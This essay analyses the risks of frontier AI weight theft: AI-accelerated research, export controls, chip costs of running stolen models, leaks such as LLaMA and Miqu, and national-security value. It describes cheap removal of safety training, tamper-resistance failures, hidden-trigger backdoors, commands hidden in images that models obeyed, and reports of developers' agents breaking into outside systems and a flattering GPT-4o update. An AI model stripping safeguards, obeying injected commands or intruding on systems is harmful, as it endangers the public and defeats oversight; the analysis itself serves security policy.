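Anthropic has published more than other developers about AI's role in its research and development, though most of the evidence comes from its own measurements. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains that the company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or worked more independently. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

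However, Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The actual speed-up could be higher because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower because people have to check its work.

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 stated that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and that the model was "far from substituting" for its research staff. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Opus 5 in July. METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5, using five tasks over ten working days of access. Anthropic considered the results of external testing consistent with its own view, but ten days of testing a model can't show much about how fast a whole company is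 working.

In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already objected that the staff survey the company used to answer the question was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the level of risk. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. For the same reason, a model could be worth stealing even if it couldn't replace a rival's researchers.

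METR's November report, based on much better access, gives a higher estimate than Anthropic's September statement. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

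The two findings are closer than they look. METR's central figure puts progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, below the twofold acceleration that Anthropic said it had not seen. Even so, Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

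METR's estimate calls for caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight.

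Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that a thief would need more than the weights. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap. If he is right, part of the advantage lies in knowing how to use the models, which a thief wouldn't learn from the weights. METR also found that staff mostly used AI as an assistant, so a thief would need good researchers of its own to get the same benefit.

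### What a faster leader changes

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumed that both sides improve at the same pace. If METR is roughly right, that may no longer hold, and the arithmetic changes. We can keep the same illustrative values (a four-month lead, an internal model three months ahead of release and a two-month delay) but assume the leader improves at twice the old pace.

| Follower's pace (old pace = 1) | Saved by stealing the released model | Saved by stealing the internal model |
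|---|---|---|
| 2, the same as the leader | 2 months | 5 months |
| 1.5 | 3.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months |

The row for a follower at the old pace is an extreme case, since rivals also have AI models to help with their research. The lag of open-weight models grew only slightly up to May 2026, which suggests that their developers were roughly keeping pace with the public frontier. But nobody outside the companies knows how far unreleased models have advanced since then. If the leader's unreleased models are pulling further ahead, a theft is worth more than the published lead suggests.

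## Do chip export controls limit the use of stolen weights?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run frontier models. Some people think weight theft would defeat this policy, because a thief with the finished weights doesn't need the training run that the controls were meant to prevent. Others think the controls would still work, because the thief would need chips to run the model for many users and to train a successor. Which view is right depends mostly on how many copies the thief wants to run.

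### How many chips does a stolen model need?

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of this memory, and a standard server contains eight H200s, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. It would fit on one server with little room for anything else, so we can assume the thief uses two.

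The rest of the memory limits how many copies can work at once. A copy here means one conversation, or one AI agent working on one task. All the copies share a single set of weights, but each stores its own record of the text it has processed so far. If each record takes up 5 gigabytes, the 1,256 gigabytes left on the two servers are enough for about 250 copies.

Speed also limits the number of copies. To produce each token, the chips fetch weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many copies together, and one fetch serves them all. Suppose each chip produces 500 tokens per second this way and each copy needs 50. Ten copies can then share a chip, so the 16 chips can run 160 copies, fewer than the memory would allow.

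That is enough to give each of twenty experts eight agents. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the two servers would cost about $35,000 a month, which a crime syndicate could afford. Developers keep their models' real speeds and memory needs secret, so the figures used here are illustrative round numbers, and the table also shows a model that needs ten times as many chips.

| Use | Copies at once | Chips needed at ten copies per chip | Chips needed at one copy per chip |
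|---|---|---|---|
| Small team of experts | 160 | 16 | 160 |
| AI research with as many agents as Anthropic | 30,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Use across a large economy | 10 million | 1 million | 10 million |

The middle row uses the number of agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. It leaves out the chips needed for the agents' experiments and for training a new model, which could easily outnumber the chips that run the agents. The ten million in the last row is a guess.

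### Does longer reasoning make stolen weights less useful?

The table assumes that each copy uses a fixed amount of compute for its work. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, pointed out that developers had begun to improve their models by using more compute for each answer. OpenAI's o1, for example, did better on hard mathematics problems when it wrote out more reasoning before answering. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as using five times as much training compute (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

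Ord argued that this trend could make weights less important to protect. He imagined training compute staying at about the level of GPT-4 while developers used 100 times as much inference compute. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run costing $78 million would cost about $5 million two years later. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost much more than training for anyone using the model on the scale of today's leading models.

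A hundredfold increase would also mean that the twenty experts in the example above would need 1,600 chips to get the same number of tasks done, costing about $3.5 million a month. Export controls might then hinder even a small team.

So far, hacking has not become that expensive. One attempt at AISI's main long test cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, so a thousand attempts would cost $85,000. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost $850, probably less than a human expert's wages for the same attack. Ord's argument is about a thief who wants to use the model on a large scale, but a cyber operation may need only a few hundred good attempts.

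Falling prices also weaken the argument, though less than they seem to. The same kind of run cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but V4-Pro is a different model. Its low price would not make a stolen copy of Opus 70 times cheaper to run, although the thief could distil Opus into a smaller model.

Ord's conclusion also depends on developers using the extra inference compute after training, when they serve customers. If they use it during training, the weights can become more valuable. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It chose moves by combining a neural network's quick estimates with a slow search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. A thief who copied the final network would have got much of the benefit of those searches without running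 them. Developers of language models now also use large amounts of inference compute during training, so stolen weights probably save a thief more than Ord's first scenario suggests.

### China's chips in late 2026

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip from its Hopper generation, which is two generations behind Rubin. His administration never approved sales of Blackwell, the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that one condition capped H200 shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping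 them, without giving a reason.

The Chinese government had largely refused to accept deliveries of H200 chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors, such as Huawei's. Its refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips could mean that it thinks the Chinese ones are good enough, or that it is accepting a shortage now to depend less on America later. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power, which supports the second explanation. Outsiders can't easily tell how many good AI chips Chinese factories can make.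 A thief who used Chinese chips would also have to adapt a model written for American hardware.

Even so, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. At ten copies per chip, each company's chips could run about 100,000 copies of a stolen model, more than three times the number of agents on Anthropic's platform. The companies need these chips for their own models and customers, but the government could probably commandeer some of them. If Beijing let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, those chips could run another six million copies.

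Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips to China's supply. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed also provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

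The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted this practice on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H200s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule treats companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other listed countries the same way. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

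In the example above, the 750 chips below the limit could run 7,500 copies, far more than a small team needs. BIS counts the chips in linked data centres together, but a thief could rent smaller amounts from unconnected companies. Ord notes that inference is much easier to spread over several sites than training is. An intelligence service might still prefer its own machines, since the operator of a foreign data centre could discover the stolen files or report the customer.

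The rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips should do more to limit training and mass use, if it survives. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power.

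### Export controls on the weights themselves

The US has also tried to control exports of weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created export classification 4E091 for them. BIS was worried that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance.

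The new classification covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. With some exceptions, companies would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, and BIS would normally have refused it, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered some closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

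BIS exempted open-weight models from its export control on model weights, along with closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exemption makes sense, because a thief gains nothing by stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. But it also meant that the control would cover fewer closed models each time a better open-weight model came out.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

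The control would have done little to stop theft directly, since thieves would ignore the licence requirement. It could have helped indirectly by keeping lawful copies out of poorly guarded foreign data centres. Because its threshold was based on training compute, it could also have missed capable models trained with less compute. Ord calculates that a model trained with only 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its user multiplied the inference compute by 10,000.

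The Commerce Department tried a different approach on 12 June 2026, when it wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models' hacking capabilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

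Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The government then lifted the restrictions, according to AFP's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026). In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown call the letter unprecedented because it treated access to a model as an export. A customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

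The US has no general export classification for model weights now that 4E091 is gone. The June letter was an attempt to control who could use a model on Anthropic's servers, and it would not have affected anyone who already had a copy of the weights.

### When can chip controls make up for weak security?

Chip controls and weight security can substitute for each other when the danger is mass use, such as running a stolen model across a whole economy or using it to read a whole population's messages. This is because tighter controls reduce the number of copies a thief can run. Suppose a developer has a 40 per cent chance of losing its weights and could halve that chance with better security. If the thief has enough chips for a million copies, better security prevents an average of 200,000 copies from running. If export controls leave the thief with enough chips for only 100,000, the same improvement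 in security prevents an average of 20,000.

Export controls can't make up for weak security if the thieves are a hacking team that needs only 160 copies of the model. The team could run them on two servers with 16 chips in total, and no realistic control would keep that many chips from a state or a well-funded gang. Controls also wouldn't stop a small group that wants help designing a weapon. If no open-weight model is good enough for what these groups want to do, protecting the weights is much more useful than restricting chips.

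Chip controls and weight security complement each other when the aim is to preserve a lead. Chip controls slow a rival's own progress, so the rival gains more from theft. In the earlier example, a follower four months behind saved two months by stealing the leader's released model. If chip controls had left it ten months behind, the same theft would have saved eight. A government that relies on chip controls to hold back a rival therefore has more reason to protect its developers' weights.

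Chip controls also help the leader pull ahead again after a theft, provided it keeps its next model from being stolen too. A thief with few chips can run the stolen model but will struggle to train a better one.

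## What happens when a stolen model loses its safeguards and spreads?

Chip controls can limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief runs, but they don't affect what each copy will help its users do. A developer's own service has several layers of safeguards that limit this help. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could not have done any of this if they had been using a stolen copy on a thief's machines.

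| Safeguard | What it depends on | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | Customers having to log in | Gone at once |
| Filters on questions and answers | Separate programs on the developer's servers | Gone at once |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer's records of use | Gone at once |
| Patches and withdrawal | Control over every running copy | Gone at once for the stolen copy |
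| Trained refusals | The weights | Still there, but cheap to train away |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | The weights | Still missing, and harder to put back |

Anyone who runs a model themselves can easily disable filters that run outside it (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). A thief who copies only the weights has no such filters to disable, because they are separate programs.

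The power to withdraw a model matters when its developer discovers a fault late. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way. That is an open-weight model it released in August 2025, and people have downloaded it more than three million times a month.

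The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of openly released weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer that expects its filters to catch dangerous requests has less reason to make the weights themselves safe than a developer that plans to publish its weights.

A theft could also weaken the safeguards on the developer's own service. The same report notes that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. A private copy of the target model would be even more useful, since they could practise on it without anyone closing their accounts.

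### How cheaply can a thief remove the refusals?

Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, said that his research group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study that did so on a version with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. If the cost grew in proportion to size, removing the safety training from a model with a trillion weights would cost less than $3,000. These results show how cheap removal can be, but they give little evidence of how dangerous a current model would be without its safeguards, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models.

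Newer models do no better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened against such attacks. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. They excluded any attack that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. For every model, at least one of the remaining attacks raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

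All 21 models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though Hossain and colleagues also tested some larger ones. Modifying a frontier model takes many more chips and better engineers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues therefore think that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse the largest open-weight models in this way (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai). A group able to steal a frontier model would often have such resources.

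However, only one group has to remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can do this and publish the result for ordinary users. This already happens with open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are in circulation, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

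Refusals can also disappear by accident. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its safety training, so a thief who only wanted to adapt a stolen model to another language might make it less safe.

Removing refusals gives a thief access only to abilities that the model already has or can quickly learn. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI used its best internal training methods to try to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. The modified versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But gpt-oss was close to the best closed models of its time in some areas. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge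 relevant to biological weapons. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than either, so OpenAI's 2025 result gives little reason to think that a model stolen today would be as limited.

### Can developers make weights resist tampering?

Some researchers are trying to embed safeguards so deeply in the weights that removing them would take almost as much work as retraining the model. Casper and colleagues find that these defences are much weaker than claimed. Papers proposing a defence often report that it survives training on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attacked the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which wouldn't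 deter a spy agency or a criminal gang.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a study in which a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

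This defence has gaps too. The same model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper to read. Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. And a developer that sells its model to biologists and security teams has commercial reasons to leave the knowledge in.

Tse and colleagues describe another method, in which researchers train selected abilities into a separate part of the model that the developer can leave out of a public release. The developer of a closed model could perhaps guard that part more strictly than the rest, so that a thief who copied the main files would not get it. Researchers have demonstrated the method only on a small scale.

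Encryption could make stolen files useless without a key, but the model normally has to be decrypted to run. Methods that compute directly on encrypted data can so far handle models with tens of millions of weights, while a frontier model may have a trillion.

### Would a thief handle the model less carefully?

Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, also worries about what kind of organisation would hold the stolen copy. Developers' plans for powerful models that may have goals of their own depend on testing the model, restricting what it can reach, and watching it closely before giving it more power. Ladish doubts that an organisation under enough pressure to steal a model would be so patient. It might hurry to scale the model up or retrain it in dangerous ways.

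This is an argument about selection. Suppose half of the organisations able to steal a frontier model would handle it carefully and half would not. If one in five of the careful ones would go through with a theft, and three in five of the careless ones, then three-quarters of the thieves would be careless. (The numbers are invented.)

The effect disappears if careful and careless organisations are equally likely to steal. Private groups that are willing to break the law are probably also more willing to take other risks. The connection is weaker for states. Most large states spy, whatever their safety standards, and the agency that steals the model may hand it to scientists who had no say in the theft.

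Even a careful thief would be less equipped than the developer to run the model safely. The weights come without the developer's test results, its monitoring software or the staff who know how the model tends to behave, and the thief won't receive later fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic had all of these, and their agents still broke into outside systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves also don't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards safe deployment.

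A state nevertheless has its own reasons for caution. It can't be sure that a stolen model will follow its orders. The developer may have trained the model to react to a secret phrase, or the model may have faults that only the developer knows about. Connecting the model to the internet could also expose the theft. A sensible intelligence service would therefore run the copy on isolated machines with few users, which would also limit the damage if the model misbehaved.

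But secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to notice mistakes. Kembery (2024) argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that regulators can't make good decisions about "hidden" models, which they don't know exist because the owners don't report or register them. A stolen model in a secret laboratory would be an extreme case of a hidden model.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese developers are cautious. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. However, Z.ai helped write the document that presents this release as an example. And unlike a company preparing a public release, an intelligence service with a secret copy does not expect outsiders to judge it.

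Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it more likely. Careless people can download open-weight models too, so this is some evidence against Ladish's worry. The evidence is weak, though, because open-weight models may not have been capable enough so far to cause a loss of control.

### Who would pass the copy on?

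A state that has stolen a leading model usually has good reasons to keep it secret. Publishing the weights would give the model to its other rivals. It would also alert the developer, which could then close the route the spies had used, and it might provoke sanctions or retaliation. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, who are affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, expect states to hide any AI breakthrough that gives them a strategic advantage, and the same reasoning applies to a stolen model.

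A state with few chips has less reason to keep a stolen model secret. It can't make much use of the model, so it might gain more by publishing the weights and destroying the leader's advantage over everyone else.

A state may also lose control of a copy it meant to keep to itself. To get the full benefit, it would have to share the model with military units, research institutes or companies, and each would be a new target for spies and source of leaks. If each holder independently had a 5 per cent chance of letting the weights out before they became obsolete, the chance that at least one of ten holders would do so is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

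Criminals have more reason to sell. But a buyer can resell the files as easily as the thief can, so the price is likely to fall after the first few sales. Criminals want models that nobody can take away from them. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan break-ins. The security company Symantec discovered the tool with a decoy that looked like an open AI service. Using a stranger's model spares the attackers the cost of computing and the risk of an account ban. Buying stolen weights would remove only the risk of a ban, since the criminals would still need chips.

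An insider could act for money, ideology, a foreign government or a new employer, and these motives can overlap. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express, the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. No court has convicted him, and the reported charge does not involve model weights.

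### What do earlier leaks show?

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a large language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In July 2023 Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

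The LLaMA leak is good evidence that published weights spread quickly and that takedown requests can't bring them back. We can't learn much from it about harm, because LLaMA was weak by today's standards and Meta had not trained it to refuse requests, so it had no safeguards to lose.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a compressed model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model. The case supports RAND's warning about installations where another organisation runs the model. It also suggests that a developer can recognise its own model after a leak, although this did not allow Mistral to recover Miqu. Mistral could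 take the leak calmly because it already had better models.

The theft of hacking tools from America's National Security Agency (NSA) is a better guide than either of these leaks to what happens when a dangerous secret gets out. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced in August 2016 that it had the tools and tried to auction them. It attracted few bids and later published many of the tools for free. A batch released in April 2017 included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows.

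Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the release, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. On 27 June NotPetya used it too, along with stolen passwords that let it spread to computers with the fix installed. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion. The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

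Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group, which other researchers have linked to China, had used versions of some of the tools at least a year before the April release. The group may have reconstructed them after the NSA used them in an attack. A secret can therefore spread quietly among states before reaching everyone else.

The Shadow Brokers case shows that even a leading intelligence agency can lose its most dangerous secrets, and that later users may be more reckless than the original owner. A stolen frontier model would be harder to run than EternalBlue, because it needs a rack of expensive chips rather than an ordinary computer. But EternalBlue stopped working on any computer with the fix, whereas a stolen model could still be used to find new flaws.

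### What can anyone do after a leak?

Nobody can recall a leaked model, because deleting one copy does nothing to the others. Developers and governments can still try to find copies, make them harder to get or use, and protect the likely targets of misuse.

A developer can mark its weights, as Mistral did, or use statistical tests to check whether one model descends from another. Tse and colleagues say that a determined thief can defeat these methods, but that the methods make anonymous misuse harder and help identify its source. They are also little help if the stolen copy stays secret, because an investigator needs access to the suspect model, or at least to its answers.

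Hosting sites can take down the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes takedowns as a significant barrier to many casual misusers but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. Removing altered versions is harder. According to Casper and colleagues, sites such as Hugging Face host so many models that they struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. Cloud companies could also check who rents enough chips to run a large model, although a team that needs only 16 chips would be easy to miss.

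After a known leak, protecting the targets probably does more good. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the developer can give security teams early access to the same model so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. Those teams may need a version with fewer refusals. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Anthropic's models wrongly flagged some of the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have since argued in a public letter that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The letter opposed a ban on open-weight models, which some of the companies publish, but the argument also applies after a theft.

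The value of early access depends on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose a stolen model has a capability that no open-weight model will match for six months. Suppose also that once defenders start work, the number of vulnerable targets halves every two, six or twelve months. The table shows the thief's total opportunities over those six months, where 1 equals one month with every target still vulnerable.

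| Time to halve the number of vulnerable targets | Defenders start when the thief does | Defenders start two months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 5.1 | 4.5 |

With a two-month head start, fast defenders halve the thief's opportunities, while slow ones cut them by only about a tenth. After six months the danger remains, but it no longer depends on the theft, because attackers can use an open-weight model instead.

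Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, though WannaCry showed how long customers take to install the fix. Defences against biological weapons usually take longer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. A leaked model that helps people make such weapons would therefore leave defenders much further behind than one that only finds software flaws.

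Governments could build some of these defences before any theft. Generous and colleagues suggest a kind of civil defence, in which rapid countermeasures to chemical and biological weapons are distributed around the country. But they note that governments have long been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never materialise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing plans for responding to security incidents don't fit the particular risks of frontier AI, and proposes that AI companies run exercises to practise responding to a model theft.

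Most of these measures work only if someone knows about the theft. If a state copies a model without leaving a trace, the developer has no reason to warn anyone, and an attack may be the first sign defenders get.

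## At what capability level does theft become a national security problem?

A state gains a military advantage from a stolen model only if the model can do something useful that the state's other models can't. Suppose, using invented scores, that a spy agency needs a model that scores 155 on Epoch's index to break into a well-defended network. If it can download a model that scores 152 and steal one that scores 158, the theft makes the break-in possible. If the break-in required only 150, the downloaded model would work, and if it required 165, neither would. The gap between the two models changes what the agency can do only if the required score falls within it.

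In *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that governments pay too much attention to the gap between American and Chinese AI. He points out that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign on its own would threaten the United States even if American systems were better. That is right about the danger from Chinese AI as a whole, but the danger from a theft depends on how much the stolen model adds to what the thief could already do.

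### What would a stolen model add to military and intelligence work?

A stolen model would probably help a thief most with hacking. The best closed models are clearly better than open-weight ones at exploiting software flaws, and even a small advantage at each step makes a long attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 19 per cent of its attacks (0.95³²), while one that is right 99 per cent of the time completes 72 per cent.

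A stolen model also lets its user hide their activity from the developer. Remler describes an almost fully automated cyber campaign in which a group that was probably Chinese used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic could document the campaign because Claude ran on the company's servers. A spy agency can get privacy by using an open-weight model or top performance by using a customer account, but it would need a stolen model to get both.

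Privacy matters just as much for analysing intercepted messages, since no intelligence service wants to send its secrets to a foreign company. A model can pick out the most interesting messages from large collections for human analysts, but domestic models can already do much of this work. NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* points out that a model needs access to a government's own intelligence data to provide useful insight, and stolen weights don't include that data.

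In military planning and logistics, the main obstacles to using AI lie outside the model. Claude reportedly helped the American military choose targets in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Remler found that the leading Chinese models solved about 50 per cent of the problems on a test of difficult software repairs, compared with more than 55 per cent for two American models. He considers the Chinese models good enough for selective use in planning and intelligence analysis. Old software, jammed communications and commanders' doubts about trusting AI hold up wider use, and they would also hold up the use of a stolen model.

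A stolen American model would help China least with surveillance. On Chinese tests of whether a model can spot text that breaks China's content rules, DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o. A Chinese thief would have to retrain an American model to do this work, which a Chinese model already does better.

The value for weapons research is harder to judge. Generous and colleagues consider problems whose answers are easy to check, such as breaking codes, designing explosive charges and detecting submarines. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. At those prices, an AI attempt is worth making even if it is three million times less likely to succeed than the human one.

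This calculation assumes that the model has some chance of success, but a thousand variations on a bad idea may have none. A better model could improve the odds, so a stolen one might be very valuable here. The damage could also last a long time. If an AI found a way to track America's submarines, the navy couldn't quickly replace them. The first of its new Columbia class has been under construction since 2020 and is due in 2031. In November 2025, however, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority.

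The threshold also depends on who steals the model, as biological weapons illustrate. On written questions from a test of practical virology, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent, compared with a human average of 22.6 per cent. Remler thinks this may not matter much to the Chinese government, which has plenty of scientists. A terrorist group with no scientists would gain more from the same model.

### Studying the victim's own AI

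A state might also steal a model because its rival's agencies use it. Claude's reported role in Iran is one example of such use, and the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a $200 million contract in 2025. With the weights, a foreign intelligence service could run the model millions of times in private to find out what it misses. It could also calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use this to design camouflage or documents that mislead the model.

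Without the weights, an attacker has to work from the model's answers or practise on an imitation. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes Chinese researchers trying both. Researchers at a university with military links hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. Another group, which included military researchers, distilled several models into an imitation and built tools to attack it.

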